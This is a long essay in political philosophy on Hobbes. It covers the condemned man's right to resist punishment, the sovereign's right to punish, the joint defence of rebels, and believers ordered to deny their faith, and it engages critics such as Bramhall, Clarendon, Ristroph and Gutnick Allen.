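Pomona College's *Punishment, the critics* argues that Clarendon assumed what he needed to prove. Michael J. Green, who wrote these notes and is not the law professor who wrote about silence, still thinks Clarendon had noticed something odd. States usually say that people must obey their orders, and Hobbes denies this in a very important case. But Green asks what a state would gain by telling condemned prisoners that they have a duty not to struggle. In Jack's case it would gain very little, since it would need the guards anyway.

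A duty to submit might be more useful for lesser sentences, because a state saves trouble if convicted people report to prison on their own. But they may do this without any sense of duty. Ristroph quotes the legal scholar Robert Cover's remark that most prisoners walk into prison because they know officers will drag or beat them into it if they don't.

Although Jack and the sovereign each have a liberty, their positions are far from equal. Jack's brother may not help him, and if the sovereign orders the bystanders to hold Jack down, they have a duty to assist. So the sovereign has claims against everyone except Jack, whereas Jack has nothing but his own strength. (Hobbes makes an exception for several people who face death together.)

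Ristroph doubts that Hobbes's rights are quite the same as Hohfeld's privileges, because Hohfeld paired each privilege with a "no-right" in the other person. A no-right is only the lack of a claim, not of every kind of right. The sovereign can therefore lack a claim to Jack's submission and still be at liberty to hang him, as Hobbes holds, so the mismatch seems slight.

Curran (2006), in *Can rights curb the Hobbesian Sovereign?*, gives a stronger reason to think Hohfeld's terms mislead. They suggest that subjects who have only liberties have no protection. But when people leave the state of nature, they give up their right to one another's bodies and take on a duty not to interfere with them. The sovereign's office also requires him to protect his subjects, though he does not owe this to them directly. Curran says that under a government the right of self-preservation becomes a protected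 right, though "not quite a claim right".

Suppose a soldier died when Jack ran, and the soldier's brother gets into Jack's cell the night before the hanging and stabs him to death. The brother commits a crime, though Jack had only hours to live and his right to defend himself was only a liberty. Curran's account explains this well. It is less clear that the brother violates a claim of Jack's. Hobbes says in chapter 15 that people who don't pay a debt injure the creditor, but that robbery and violence are injuries to the commonwealth. On this view, subjects owe the duty not to stab Jack mainly to the sovereign. This protection ends on the scaffold, where the sovereign who provided it has Jack killed. Hohfeld's two liberties describe the hanging accurately, but they leave out most of what protected Jack until then.

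### Whose authority the executioner has

Two liberties are enough to answer Clarendon but not Schrock. Enemies in the state of nature also have a liberty to kill each other, so if the sovereign has only this liberty, the hanging is an act of war, even though it follows a trial. Schrock concludes, in a line that Petrakis quotes, that Hobbes "fails to discover and exhibit a right to punish" and so gives us neither a sovereign nor a commonwealth.

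Pomona College's *Gauthier on Hobbes* (2014) describes how the philosopher David Gauthier tried to rescue the theory. Gauthier thought that authorizing someone means letting them use one's rights. Since people have no right to harm themselves, they can't authorize the sovereign to harm them. Gauthier thought Hobbes saw this and fell back on an older version of the theory, in which subjects only stand out of the sovereign's way. He suggested Hobbes could have said that each subject authorizes the punishment of everyone else. An executioner who hanged Jack would then be acting for Peter, Hugh and the other subjects, but not for Jack.

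Ristroph similarly thinks that by breaking the law, Jack has returned to a state of nature with the sovereign, who remains the sovereign of everyone else. The sovereign has only a natural right to use violence against Jack, but the other subjects have authorized him, and he acts for their benefit while Jack acts only for himself. Ristroph therefore calls punishment "imperfectly legitimate", since the person punished never agreed to it.

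This account of punishment is sensible, but it is hard to find in Hobbes. Green objects that Hobbes needs subjects to authorize what the sovereign does to them personally. Otherwise Uriah could have complained of injustice when David arranged his death, and no one could object to a usurper on the ground that the condemned person had not authorized him. Green also doubts that Hobbes's theory needs this repair, because a sovereign with an unlimited right of nature does not need to borrow his subjects' rights.

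Petrakis adds that if every criminal returned to the state of nature, Hobbes's distinction between criminals and enemies would disappear. Hobbes says that the penalties set by law are for subjects, and that people who renounce their subjection may suffer whatever the sovereign likes. A cow thief hasn't renounced his subjection. If stealing the cow made him an enemy, the rules about hearings and fixed penalties would never apply to anyone guilty, and it's hard to see why Hobbes would have written them.

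Gauthier later moved away from his own repair. In the chapter *Hobbes on Sovereign Authority*, he finds that Hobbes both asserts and denies that people may authorize their own punishment. He offers a "Neo-Hobbesian" definition under which they may, if they expect to gain from the system of punishment. Suppose that Jack would have one chance in five of dying violently without a government, and has one chance in a thousand of being executed with one. It makes sense for him to authorize a system that hangs deserters, including him if he deserts. It also makes sense for him to fight once he is on the scaffold, because by then nothing else can save him.

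### Owning an act without permitting it

Green thinks Hobbes can reach the same result without a new definition. He begins with the puzzling paragraph of chapter 28, which Pomona College's *Hobbes on the right to punish* (2014) analyzes step by step. Hobbes argues that subjects can't have given the sovereign the right to punish because they can't take on a duty to submit, which follows only if the right to punish is a claim right. He then says that the sovereign has the right anyway, by nature, which is true only if it is a liberty. Green thinks Hobbes changed the meaning of "right" halfway through without noticing, which made a large problem appear and then vanish.

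But if the sovereign already has this liberty, something else must explain why Hobbes wants the condemned man to be an author. Green suggests that authorizing an act can mean taking ownership of it without giving anyone permission to do it. If Peter pays a man to murder a rival clothier, Peter is responsible for the murder as his own act, even though he had no right to kill the rival and so had none to pass on to the killer. In the same way, Jack can own his hanging without having had a right to hang himself, and without having promised not to resist.

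Hobbes seems to have thought of responsibility in this way. In chapter 16 he says that if a representative has covenanted to obey the author and acts against a law of nature on his orders, the author breaks that law, not the representative. In chapter 27 he says that when one person commits a crime on another's authority, both are criminals. Petrakis points out that in this second case the person who ordered the crime can't complain of it against the one who carried it out, who was only his instrument. Hobbes wants authorization to have the same effect on Jack, who can't call his hanging an injustice.

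Petrakis uses these examples to separate two things subjects do when they say "I authorize and give up my right of governing myself". By authorizing, they make the sovereign's acts their own. By giving up a right, they bind themselves not to hinder him. The right to punish then has three parts with different origins. The sovereign's liberty to use violence comes from nature. It belongs to him alone because his subjects gave theirs up, and it is public because they all authorized its use. Jack's right to resist conflicts with none of these, since he can own an act without having promised to submit to it.

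Petrakis also accepts Arthur Yates's suggestion that readers have mistaken the question Hobbes was asking. According to Yates, Hobbes wanted to know how the sovereign could acquire a right to punish when nobody in the state of nature had one to give him. This reading makes good sense of Hobbes's remark that a promise to help hurt someone gives no right to punish unless the promiser already has that right. But Hobbes begins that paragraph by saying that nobody is bound not to resist violence, so he must have been thinking about resistance as well.

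Chapter 16 raises a more serious difficulty. Hobbes defines acting by authority there as acting by commission or licence "from him whose right it is", which seems to mean that the author always has the right and lends it to the representative, as Gauthier thought. Petrakis replies that authors sometimes lend a right but need not. Hobbes's examples of authorized wrongdoing support him, but he has to treat the definition as describing the usual case.

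Hobbes also had a reason to want ownership without a duty to submit. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had argued that criminals voluntarily oblige themselves to undergo punishment. Hobbes could not accept this, so he needed another explanation of why punishment does the criminal no injustice. Green thinks authorization was that explanation.

Green thinks authorization matters to the other subjects too, though he admits that he finds this hard to explain. It marks the sovereign's use of force as limited by rules. When Peter watches the hanging, he sees what happens to convicted deserters and knows he can avoid it by not deserting. If he thought the sovereign was at war with his subjects, he would have reason to strike first, and they would all be back in the condition that chapter 13 describes. The limit is only an expectation, since a sovereign who hanged people at random would do his subjects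 no injustice, though he would frighten them into plotting against him.

Another interpretation relies on Hobbes's two Latin words for power, *potestas* (legal power) and *potentia* (actual strength). On this view, subjects authorize the legal system to condemn them, but carrying out the sentence depends on the sovereign's strength, which they have not directly authorized and so may resist. This fits Jack's attitude well, since he can accept that the court was entitled to sentence him and still run for the wall. But Hobbes defines punishment as evil inflicted by authority, and evil inflicted by a usurper is not punishment because the condemned person is not its author. So Jack must be an author of the hanging as well as the sentence.

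Green and Petrakis separate ownership from permission, and their reading fits the text best. It lets Hobbes say both that subjects left the right to punish to the sovereign and that the condemned man is the author of his punishment, and it keeps him a subject until he dies. Schrock and the early Gauthier have to set aside the passages about authorship, whereas this reading only loosens one definition in chapter 16.

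### One man with two wills

The separation does not remove the contradiction that made Petrakis want to narrow the right to resist. His example is a bank robber, but the argument also applies to Jack. When Jack runs from the battle, he violates a ban on desertion that he has authorized, and Hobbes would blame bad reasoning. But when the sovereign wills to hang Jack and Jack wills to escape, Hobbes thinks both are reasoning well. Jack therefore has two sound wills that contradict each other, one of them through the sovereign, and he gets a new pair each time he breaks loose and the guards chase him. Petrakis compares him to a patient with several personalities, although such personalities usually take turns and Jack has both wills at once.

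Jack probably doesn't have two wills in any sense that matters to his sanity. Hobbes defines the will as the last appetite in deliberating, the desire a person finally acts on. Jack has no appetite for being hanged. The sovereign deliberated, and Jack is merely answerable for the result. Sheridan notes that Hobbes's comparison with the theatre is misleading here, because a playwright writes the actor's lines, while the sovereign decides for himself what his subjects' interests require. Similarly, a woman whose lawyer settles her case must accept the settlement as hers, but she can hate it without being mad.

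Hobbes does say in chapter 17 that subjects "submit their wills" to the sovereign's will, which sounds more like what Petrakis has in mind. But if this submission covered Jack's will to stay alive, it would amount to a promise not to resist, which Hobbes says nobody can make.

Schrock raises a similar worry by comparing the prisoner with Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens safely, and then struggled to get free. Homer would have counted it as a moral loss if Odysseus had broken the ropes and gone to the Sirens, but Hobbes sees no loss when a condemned man who once said "kill me" breaks free.

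The comparison with Odysseus is a good one, but it helps Hobbes more than Schrock supposes. The ropes were saving Odysseus's life while he struggled against them, so his earlier order to be tied up served him better than his later wish to be freed. Hanging will not save Jack. He accepted a government that hangs people because the threat would make him safer, and he now fights the executioner for the same reason, to protect his own life.

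### Respect for the person on the scaffold

Ristroph believes modern states should learn from Hobbes's position. Retributivists, who think punishment is justified because criminals deserve it, often say that punishing criminals respects them. The philosopher Herbert Morris argued that a criminal takes an unfair advantage over people who restrain themselves, and that punishing him restores the balance and treats his crime as a real choice. Ristroph finds this hollow because it is hard to stigmatise people and respect them at the same time, and because American prisons strip-search inmates and control when they eat, sleep and wash.

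Ristroph thinks we respect a criminal by admitting that his punishment, however necessary for the rest of us, is not good for him and that he does no wrong by resisting it. Most people already accept something like this when they agree that nobody should have to dig his own grave. Socrates refused his friend Crito's offer to help him escape and drank the hemlock, as the Athenians had sentenced him to do. Ristroph thinks Hobbes would not have blamed him if he had escaped.

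She does not expect states to tolerate attacks on their officers. She proposes that we think of some legal rights, such as the rights to silence and to present a defence, as peaceful, enforceable counterparts to the right to resist. The guilty would then have these rights as much as the innocent, whether or not the rights helped courts find the truth. This is her own extension of Hobbes, whose sovereign has no duty to respect either right. She also thinks that if we admitted what punishment does to people, we would punish much less often and less severely.

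Part of Ristroph's case is that criminals never authorize their own punishment, which is hard to reconcile with what Hobbes says about usurpers. But her argument about respect requires only that Jack never promised to submit. The sovereign may tell Jack that the hanging is Jack's own act and that he has no complaint, but can't tell him that he ought not to resist.

This kind of respect would limit how a modern state punishes, even though the sovereign can show it and still hang Jack. As Ristroph notes, American law treats escaping from custody and resisting arrest as separate offences with their own penalties. If prisoners do no wrong by trying to get away, it is hard to justify punishing them for the attempt, at least when they hurt nobody. An extra penalty would mean nothing to Jack, but it would matter to Clare, who has ten years to serve for fraud. If she slipped out of prison unnoticed,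 a state that respected her in Ristroph's sense could still hunt her down and make her finish the ten years, but it would not add any more for the escape.

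## Rebels who already face death

If Jack's brother climbed the scaffold with a sword to save him, he would act unjustly, even if Jack were innocent. In chapter 21, Hobbes says that nobody has the liberty to resist the sword of the commonwealth in defence of another man, "guilty or innocent", because such a liberty would take away the sovereign's means of protecting everyone. If a condemned man's friends could all fight for him without injustice, the guards might have to fight a large group at every hanging.

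Hobbes makes an exception for "a great many men together" who have already resisted the sovereign unjustly, or have committed a capital crime for which each of them expects to die. He says they may join together and defend one another because they are only defending their lives, which a guilty man may do as well as an innocent one.

### One revolt from rising to pardon

Suppose Ralph, a miller, leads two hundred neighbours into an old castle and drives off the officers who have come to collect a war tax. Simon, a farmhand, goes with him, while Simon's sister Joan stays at home.

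The rising was unjust because nobody was threatening the men's lives, and by taking up arms they broke the covenant in which they had given up governing themselves. They would have been just as wrong if the tax had been foolish.

The sovereign then announces that he will hang everyone in the castle. Ralph and Simon each have the same liberty to resist as a prisoner on the scaffold, but the threat does not make the earlier rising just.

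The men now defend one another, with Simon guarding the gate and Ralph watching the wall. Hobbes says that if they bear arms "to maintain what they have done", here by keeping the tax collectors out, they commit "no new unjust act", and that if they fight only to save themselves, they do nothing unjust at all. He seems to mean that men who fight on for their cause are still in the wrong but commit no fresh wrong, much as a thief who keeps a stolen cow does not commit a second theft. A shot from the wall may serve both the cause and self-defence, so it is hard to tell which a man is fighting for.

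A pardon helps to settle this, because a man who only wants to live will leave when he can do so safely. Hobbes says that rebels who are offered a pardon can no longer plead self-defence, and that it becomes unlawful for them to keep defending the rest. The sovereign can therefore pardon Simon and the other followers without pardoning Ralph. Simon must then stop helping Ralph, who keeps only his own liberty to resist.

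Hobbes says an "offer" of pardon ends the rebels' plea of self-defense, whereas a suspect may refuse to confess until he has an "assurance" of pardon. But an offer that nobody could believe should not end the plea, since a man who expects to be hanged after he surrenders is still defending his life. If a ruler has tricked earlier rebels with false offers, later rebels have a better reason to keep fighting.

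The sovereign might instead offer to spare the men's lives and imprison them for ten years. Hobbes thinks nobody can give up the right to resist imprisonment, so Simon could still fight the officers who came for him. But Hobbes lets the men join together only because each expects death. Once none of them expects to hang, it seems each may resist his own arrest but not help the others.

### Helping others to save oneself

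Sir Robert Filmer, a royalist writer of the time, thought Hobbes had contradicted his own ban on defending the guilty. According to Gutnick Allen, Filmer also thought the exception weakened the sovereign's power to punish criminals.

The two rules fit together if each man is exercising his own right of self-defence and needs the others' help to do it. Simon guards the gate because the soldiers will hang him if they get in, and he needs Ralph on the wall for the same reason. Joan is in no danger, so if she smuggles gunpowder into the castle, she is only helping other people resist the sovereign, and the ban applies to her as it does to Jack's brother.

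A son who lives on his father's earnings is a harder case, because his survival may also depend on another man's. Gutnick Allen thinks the son still may not defend his father from the hangman. In her view, the men in Hobbes's passage may help only those who are helping them at that moment. Some such limit is necessary because most people depend on somebody, and if dependence were enough, most condemned men would have someone who could lawfully rescue them.

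On this explanation, the exception does not cover resistance out of loyalty. Suppose Simon finds a tunnel and could escape safely at night, but stays because he will not abandon Ralph. He no longer needs Ralph's help to survive, so he is resisting the sovereign for Ralph's sake. Hobbes justifies the liberty only by saying that the men "but defend their lives", though the phrase "assist and defend one another" may sound broader.

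That reason may also apply to people who did not commit their crimes together. Twenty prisoners awaiting execution for separate murders would each have a better chance of escaping if they attacked the guards at once. Gutnick Allen plays down the danger of joint defence on the grounds that the state already had to protect itself against everyone involved. But twenty prisoners who cooperate are much more dangerous than twenty who struggle one at a time, so a prudent sovereign would keep them in separate cells.

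### Usurpers, peoples and corporations

Hobbes's exception applies regardless of why the men rebelled, while earlier defenders of resistance usually began with what was wrong with the ruler. Gutnick Allen compares their theories with Hobbes's and argues that Hobbes designed parts of his own to defeat them.

Many of these writers distinguished a usurper, who had seized power without title to it, from a lawful king who ruled as a tyrant. They often allowed private persons to act against a usurper. The Protestant theologian Theodore Beza wrote in 1574 that if the magistrates failed to act, each citizen should resist the usurper with all his strength. Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit, held in 1612 that only public authority could justify killing a ruler. But he also held that a usurper was continually at war with the state, and that the state could be taken to have entrusted its authority to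 every individual.

Hobbes seems to agree in *De Cive*, where he says that a man who rules without right is an enemy and may be killed as an enemy. He leaves this out of *Leviathan*, where it would have helped rebels little, because subjects there owe obedience to whoever can protect them, however he came to power. Hobbes adds that scarcely any state had beginnings that could be justified in conscience.

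Suárez gave private persons almost no right to act against a lawful king who had become a tyrant. He thought the people as a whole had granted the king power on condition that he govern for the common good, and that they could depose him after public deliberation if he did not. Hobbes's sovereign makes no covenant with his subjects, so he has no such condition to break.

A theory like Suárez's also has to explain how a whole people can act. The *Vindiciae, Contra Tyrannos*, a French Protestant tract of 1579, has the magistrates act for the people because its author distrusted the "rushing multitude". He drew on medieval lawyers who had treated a people as a corporation, a single legal person that could own property and act through representatives. On this theory, the king is greater than any one of his subjects but less than all of them together. Henry Parker used the same argument on behalf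 of the English Parliament in 1642.

Hobbes agreed that a people could be a single person, but only through its sovereign, so nobody else can act for the people against him. If the members of a parliament take up arms against a sovereign king, they do so as several hundred men who have each broken a covenant, and they cannot claim to be acting as the people.

This answer does not affect what individuals may do to save their own lives, and Gutnick Allen points out that it was individual rights that worried critics such as Bramhall. Ralph's men do not need to be a corporation to hold the castle. Their liberty is wider than the rights that earlier writers defended, because a gang of murderers has it too, even under a good king. But they may use it only to stay alive, not to depose or punish the king.

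### The "Rebel's Catechism"

The joint-defence passage provoked Bramhall's best-known charge against Hobbes. In 1658, Bramhall asked why *Leviathan* should not be renamed the "Rebells catechism", since Hobbes allowed conspirators to "make good their unlawfull attempts by armes". Gutnick Allen cites the historian Jon Parkin's view that this reading soon became the semi-official interpretation of Hobbes after the monarchy returned in 1660.

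Bramhall thought subjects could oppose a king's unjust commands only with prayers and tears, or at most by running away. By this standard, even a prisoner who struggles alone on the scaffold acts wrongly.

Hobbes, in *An Answer to a Book Published by Dr. Bramhall*, published posthumously in 1682, complained that Bramhall had picked sentences out of *Leviathan* and set them down "without their Proofs". The proof matters here, since Hobbes allows joint defence only because nobody can give up the right to defend his own life, and he calls the first rising unjust in the same passage. Even in context, though, Bramhall had reason to dislike part of the argument. If fighting on for the cause is no new injustice, a man who has rebelled for a day commits no further injustice by rebelling for a year, and so has little reason to stop.

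Hobbes relies on the offer of pardon to change this. Clarendon, in *A Survey of Mr Hobbes His Leviathan*, called it "a very childish security". He thought men strong enough to defend their lives against the law would not lay down their arms merely to keep their lives.

Clarendon is probably right about an army that is winning, but Ralph's men are in a weaker position. If Simon suspects that half the others will accept the pardon, he has a strong reason to accept it too, before they leave him to face the soldiers. The sovereign can add pressure by announcing that the offer ends on Sunday. So a pardon may well break up a small revolt, though it would have done much less against an army like Parliament's in the 1640s.

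Some critics connected the passage with the civil war. Clarendon suspected that Hobbes wanted to excuse men who had become powerful enough to defend their crimes. William Lucy, who attacked *Leviathan* in 1673, said that the passage justified the killing of Charles I. But Charles was the army's prisoner before his execution in 1649, and Hobbes says in chapter 21 that a captive king keeps his right to rule. Beheading a prisoner is also very different from fighting off soldiers who have come to hang you. The men who tried Charles could reply that he would have hanged them if he had returned to power, so Lucy's charge depends partly on how far in the future a danger can be and still justify self-defence.

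### Continuing a rebellion and starting one

Sreedhar thinks the right of self-preservation extends to starting a rebellion. Martinich quotes her argument that if people may continue a rebellion to preserve themselves, there is no reason to think they may not start one for the same purpose. He compares this to a driver's defence for running a red light. A driver already in the middle of the junction may have a right to keep going, but this does not show that she had a right to enter it.

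The comparison fits Ralph's men well because they created their own danger. Nobody was going to hang them until they rose against the tax, just as the driver would have been safe if she had waited at the light.

But if a lorry with failed brakes is coming up behind the driver and will crush her if she waits, she may cross on red, because the danger came before she broke the rule. Similarly, suppose the sovereign wrongly believes that Joan's village sheltered Ralph, and sends soldiers to kill everyone in it. The innocent villagers each expect to die. If guilty people may join together to save their lives, it would be absurd to forbid innocent people to do so. Sreedhar is therefore right that people may sometimes take up arms together without having rebelled before.

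Martinich would limit the right to immediate threats. He argues that rebels have to plan against more distant dangers, and that subjects gave up the right to do this when they gave up governing themselves. This limit is a little too strict for the passage. Ralph's men expect to die, and Hobbes lets them join together even if the soldiers are still a week's march away. Joan's neighbours could bar the road as soon as they heard about the order. But they would need better evidence than a general belief that the sovereign was cruel.

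Sreedhar extends the right further. She thinks Hobbes releases subjects from obedience when they judge that the sovereign is not providing for their security, and that joining with others to change the government may then be their best way to survive. Martinich objects that Hobbes lists private judgment of good and evil among the things that weaken a commonwealth. Hobbes can't be ruling out all private judgment, since Joan has to judge for herself whether the soldiers are coming to kill her. But if she judges that her life would be safer under another government and fights for one, she takes back the right of governing herself.

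Gutnick Allen also rejects the inference from a right to survive to a right to change the government. She thinks the true liberties allow only a direct, proportionate and necessary response to danger, so a starving man may take bread but may not overthrow the ruler who let him starve. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes tells the sovereign how to respond to uprisings caused by great need: punish the leaders rather than "the poore seduced People". In her view, he spares the followers because the sovereign had failed to teach them their duty, not because they had a right to rise. Hobbes's call to punish the leaders is some evidence for this, since it treats them as lawbreakers.

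Her other objection is that people who rebel because they think the state has failed them no longer regard themselves as its subjects. They may fight as anyone may in war, but they aren't using a liberty that belongs to subjects. She applies the same distinction to the joint-defence passage. In her view, men who have already rebelled are enemies of the state, while criminals who face execution are still subjects. She cites what Hobbes says about pardon as evidence that the criminals are still subjects. Only a covenant can create an obligation, so an offer of pardon alone could not make it unlawful to fight on unless the men already had a duty to obey.

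This is a good argument, but it seems to apply to the rebels as well. Hobbes does not distinguish them from the criminals when he discusses the offer of pardon, so if the offer shows that the criminals are still subjects, it shows the same about men who have "resisted the sovereign power". Perhaps he is thinking of men like Ralph's, who drive off the king's tax collectors without denying that he is their king. If they renounced him altogether, they would be enemies, and his offer of pardon would bind them only if they accepted it and submitted to him again.

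The difference could matter a great deal to Simon if the castle falls. A subject is entitled to a hearing and to no more than the legal penalty, but an enemy has neither protection. As Gutnick Allen emphasises, the sovereign decides who counts as a rebel, so Simon can't guarantee himself a trial by insisting that he is loyal. But he can give up his claim to be treated as a subject by shouting from the wall that he no longer has a king.

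## The believer ordered to deny the faith

Unlike Ralph's men, who broke the law and then fought to save their lives, Agnes, a dyer, has broken no law. She is a Christian, but her king is not. He orders all his subjects, on pain of death, to bow to an idol and declare that Jesus was not the Christ. She thinks she will lose eternal life if she obeys.

If subjects may resist someone who threatens a few decades of life, it seems they may at least refuse a command that threatens eternal life. But this rule could excuse almost any disobedience. A preacher who wanted Agnes to stop paying taxes would only have to convince her that God damns taxpayers. In chapter 43 of *Leviathan*, reprinted in volume III of *The English Works*, Hobbes calls the difficulty of obeying both God and man the most frequent pretext for sedition and civil war in Christian countries.

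### What salvation requires

Hobbes accepts the principle behind Agnes's refusal. He says that if obeying a command means eternal death, "it were madness to obey it", but that refusing is unjust if a subject can obey without losing eternal life. He then tries to show that sovereigns hardly ever give commands that would damn those who obey, because God requires only faith in Christ and obedience to laws.

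By obedience Hobbes means a serious effort to obey, because God accepts the will to obey as if it were the act. The laws to be obeyed are the laws of nature, and the most important of them requires people to keep their covenants and therefore to obey their sovereign. So when Agnes obeys the king's ordinary laws, she does part of what salvation requires.

The only article of faith she needs is that Jesus is the Christ, the king God promised through the prophets. Other beliefs, such as that God created the world, follow from this one, and she holds them implicitly even if she can't work them out. One of Hobbes's arguments is that the Bible describes faith as easy. The thief on the cross was saved after saying a few words, which showed only that he believed Jesus was a king. If people had to assent to every doctrine that churches dispute, nothing would be harder than being a Christian.

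On this account, a Christian king can't put his subjects' salvation at risk, because he allows belief in the one article that salvation requires. He may draw false conclusions from that article and have them taught, but a subject who repeats them will not be damned for it. Agnes's case is different because her king denies the article itself.

### Naaman in the house of Rimmon

In chapter 42, Hobbes says that a king who forbids belief in Christ achieves nothing, because "belief and unbelief never follow men's commands". Jolley (2022), in *Hobbes and Religious Freedom*, illustrates this with an offer of a million dollars to anyone who comes to believe in the Trinity. People may want the money and still be unable to believe on request, and a threat of torture works no better.

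The king can still control what Agnes says. Hobbes treats words spoken on the king's order as an outward gesture of obedience, like a bow. His example is Naaman, a Syrian in the Bible who came to believe in the God of Israel. Naaman still had to bow in the house of the god Rimmon, because his master leaned on his arm while worshipping there. Naaman asked for God's pardon, and the prophet Elisha told him to go in peace. Hobbes concludes that a Christian who keeps the faith in her heart has the same liberty.

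But Jesus says that he will deny before his Father anyone who denies him before men. Hobbes answers that when a subject acts under compulsion, to obey the law and not to express her own mind, the action "is not his, but his sovereign's", so the denial is the king's and not Agnes's.

Subjects authorize the sovereign's acts and are supposed to own them, so if the denial is the king's act, it seems to become Agnes's again. The case of David and Uriah suggests an answer. Like Uriah, Agnes can't call what the king does to her unjust, but the sin of giving the order is the king's, as it was David's. Owning an act also doesn't commit her to believing what it expresses. Jolley compares her to a client who authorizes her lawyer's brief without believing its argument, because it is too technical for her to follow.

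The principle covers actions as well as words. If the king ordered Agnes to light the fire under another Christian, the same reasoning would make the killing the king's sin alone. She could still refuse, since chapter 21 lets subjects decline dishonourable tasks that somebody else can do, but she would have no religious reason to do so.

### A Muslim ordered to church

Hobbes expects Christians to say that this doctrine is incompatible with true Christianity, so he asks them to consider a subject of a Christian ruler who is secretly a Muslim. If the ruler orders him to attend church on pain of death, must he die rather than go? If Christians say yes, they allow all private persons to disobey their rulers for the sake of their religion, "true or false". If they say no, they claim a right for themselves that they deny to him, and so break Jesus's rule of treating others as they would want to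 be treated themselves.

Bramhall replied that the two cases differ, because the Muslim's conscience is mistaken and the Christian's is rightly informed. In his answer to Bramhall, reprinted in volume 4 of *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*, Hobbes merely professes ignorance of the bishop's "case-divinity" and complains that it relies on the decrees of popes. He had a better reply in chapter 43, where he asks who is to judge. The Muslim also thinks his conscience is rightly informed, and a rule that lets only the rightly informed disobey will in practice excuse everyone who feels certain.

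The dilemma leaves out the possibility that the ruler may have been wrong to give the order. The rule about treating others also applies to kings, although they answer only to God for breaking it. Hobbes partly admits this. He blames both heathen princes and those who have held power in Christian churches for "compelling men to speak what they thought not". He believes that since the first four general councils, church authorities have killed more Christians for religion alone than the heathen emperors did.

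### Who counts as a martyr

If Agnes may bow, the martyrs whom Christians honour seem to have died needlessly. Hobbes avoids this conclusion by defining martyrdom narrowly. "Martyr" means witness, and strictly only people who knew Jesus and saw him after the resurrection can be witnesses to it. Later preachers are "second martyrs", who report what others saw. They must testify that Jesus is the Christ, not defend a doctrine that brings the clergy power or money, and they must have a commission to preach to unbelievers, because believers need no witness. Testimony makes someone a martyr, so a martyr can die a natural death.

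Many of the Protestants burned under Queen Mary in the 1550s had denied that the bread and wine of communion become Christ's body and blood. By this definition, dying for that denial did not make them martyrs. Agnes wouldn't be one either, since nobody has sent her to preach. Hobbes says someone in her position has no duty to die for the faith and shouldn't complain if those who never gave her the task don't reward her.

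A pastor does have such a duty. Bramhall asked why St Peter wept bitterly after denying Jesus, if denial was harmless. Hobbes replies that Peter was an apostle, who had volunteered to preach to people he knew might kill him. A pastor who bows to an idol abandons his charge and misleads other Christians, while an ordinary believer who does it out of fear "doth well". Peter in effect enlisted, as Jack did, while Agnes, like Hugh, whom the officers picked, never volunteered.

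Hobbes thinks people give up rights only for some good to themselves. A pastor who believes in heaven could still bind himself in this way, because he expects a very large good from doing so. His undertaking fits that rule better than Jack's does, though it fits badly with the claim that people lay down rights only to avoid death, wounds and prison.

Hobbes also quotes his own remark from *Leviathan* that a believer with the courage to die rather than worship an idol would "do better". This is hard to reconcile with chapter 43. If Agnes can bow without losing eternal life, her refusal should be unjust, and she can hardly do better by committing an injustice. One way to reconcile the two is to apply the test for dangerous or dishonourable orders. A single dyer who won't bow does not endanger the peace, so she may refuse without injustice, although her soul would be safe either way. Hobbes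 doesn't say this, but it would explain why he can praise her.

### Dying instead of obeying in *De Cive*

Nine years earlier, Hobbes had given believers different advice in *De Cive*. Chapter 18 also says that it would be madness to obey a command that leads to eternal death, and reduces the necessary faith to one article. But it counts renouncing that article as treason against God. Christians under a ruler of another religion owe him obedience in all worldly matters, but in matters of worship they should follow "some Christian church". If they cannot obey him, they should "Goe to Christ by Martyrdome" rather than resist.

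*De Cive* already distinguishes faith from profession, and Hobbes mentions people who profess things outwardly for fear of the laws. He uses the distinction to argue that Christians should profess whatever further doctrines a lawful church lays down, whether or not they believe them, but not to let them deny Christ. Martinich, whom Jolley cites, noticed that *Leviathan* changes the earlier view.

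The change suits the later theory. In *De Cive*, Agnes has two authorities to obey, because her king doesn't control the church that instructs her about worship. *Leviathan* leaves only the king. The change also means that he doesn't have to execute peaceful subjects, and that they don't have to choose between his law and their salvation.

### Refusing without taking up arms

Both books forbid believers to fight for their religion. Hobbes says in *Leviathan* that Christians under an infidel king need not take risks for their faith. Those who do should look to heaven for their reward, and may not complain about the king, let alone fight him. He adds that anyone who isn't glad of a just occasion for martyrdom is only pretending to have the faith in order to excuse disobedience.

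Hobbes argues partly against Cardinal Bellarmine, who held that Christians may not tolerate a king who tries to draw them into heresy or unbelief, and that the pope decides when to depose him. Bellarmine said the early Christians put up with Nero only because they were too weak to remove him. Hobbes answers that Jesus could have called on twelve legions of angels, and that the apostles taught obedience for the sake of conscience. In his view, choosing an infidel as king may sometimes be unjust, but deposing him afterwards is always unjust because it breaks the covenant.

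Agnes still has the right to defend her body. If Jack may struggle with the executioner, so may she, though struggling would weaken her claim to be glad of martyrdom. If the king condemned her whole congregation, they would seem to have the same liberty as Ralph's men to defend one another until he offered a pardon. If he offered to pardon everybody who bowed, Hobbes would presumably say that they could no longer plead self-defence, because bowing would do them no harm. Agnes would object that accepting the pardon would destroy her soul.

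### The charge of hypocrisy

Bramhall summed up the doctrine as permission to "comply with the times". He thought it let people value their lives or limbs more than their God, and asked whether Hobbes was wiser than Daniel, who went to the lions because he would not obey an idolatrous decree. Hobbes called "comply with the times" a "spiteful paraphrase". He said that Daniel was a worthy champion but that God does not require everyone to be one, and added that Bramhall had probably written more bravely than he would have acted. *Castigations of Hobbes's Animadversions and The Catching of Leviathan, 1657–1658* (Jackson, 2009) describes Bramhall as an exiled bishop, so the remark was a little unfair.

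Hobbes has a reasonable defence against the charge of hypocrisy. He takes worship to mean showing by outward signs that one thinks highly of something. When Agnes bows with a soldier standing over her, her bow shows that she wants to live, and anyone who knows about the order can see that. She deceives only people who don't know she is under threat. Pastors are different because other Christians look to them for guidance.

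Hobbes's use of Naaman is weaker. The preface to a 1732 printing of Durham's *Heaven upon Earth* calls it a great and gross mistake. It says that Elisha never gave permission and only wished Naaman well as he left, and that some scholars think Naaman was asking forgiveness for bowing in the past. Even if he meant the future, he asked for pardon, which would be strange if the act were entirely his master's. The story supports mercy towards frightened believers better than it supports the claim that they have done nothing wrong.

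Mercy may be enough in many cases. Hobbes cites a canon from about the time of the Council of Nicaea that imposed years of penance on Christians who had denied Christ because others seduced them, not out of terror. He infers that the church would have been gentler with people who denied him to escape death.

### Whether this makes room for toleration

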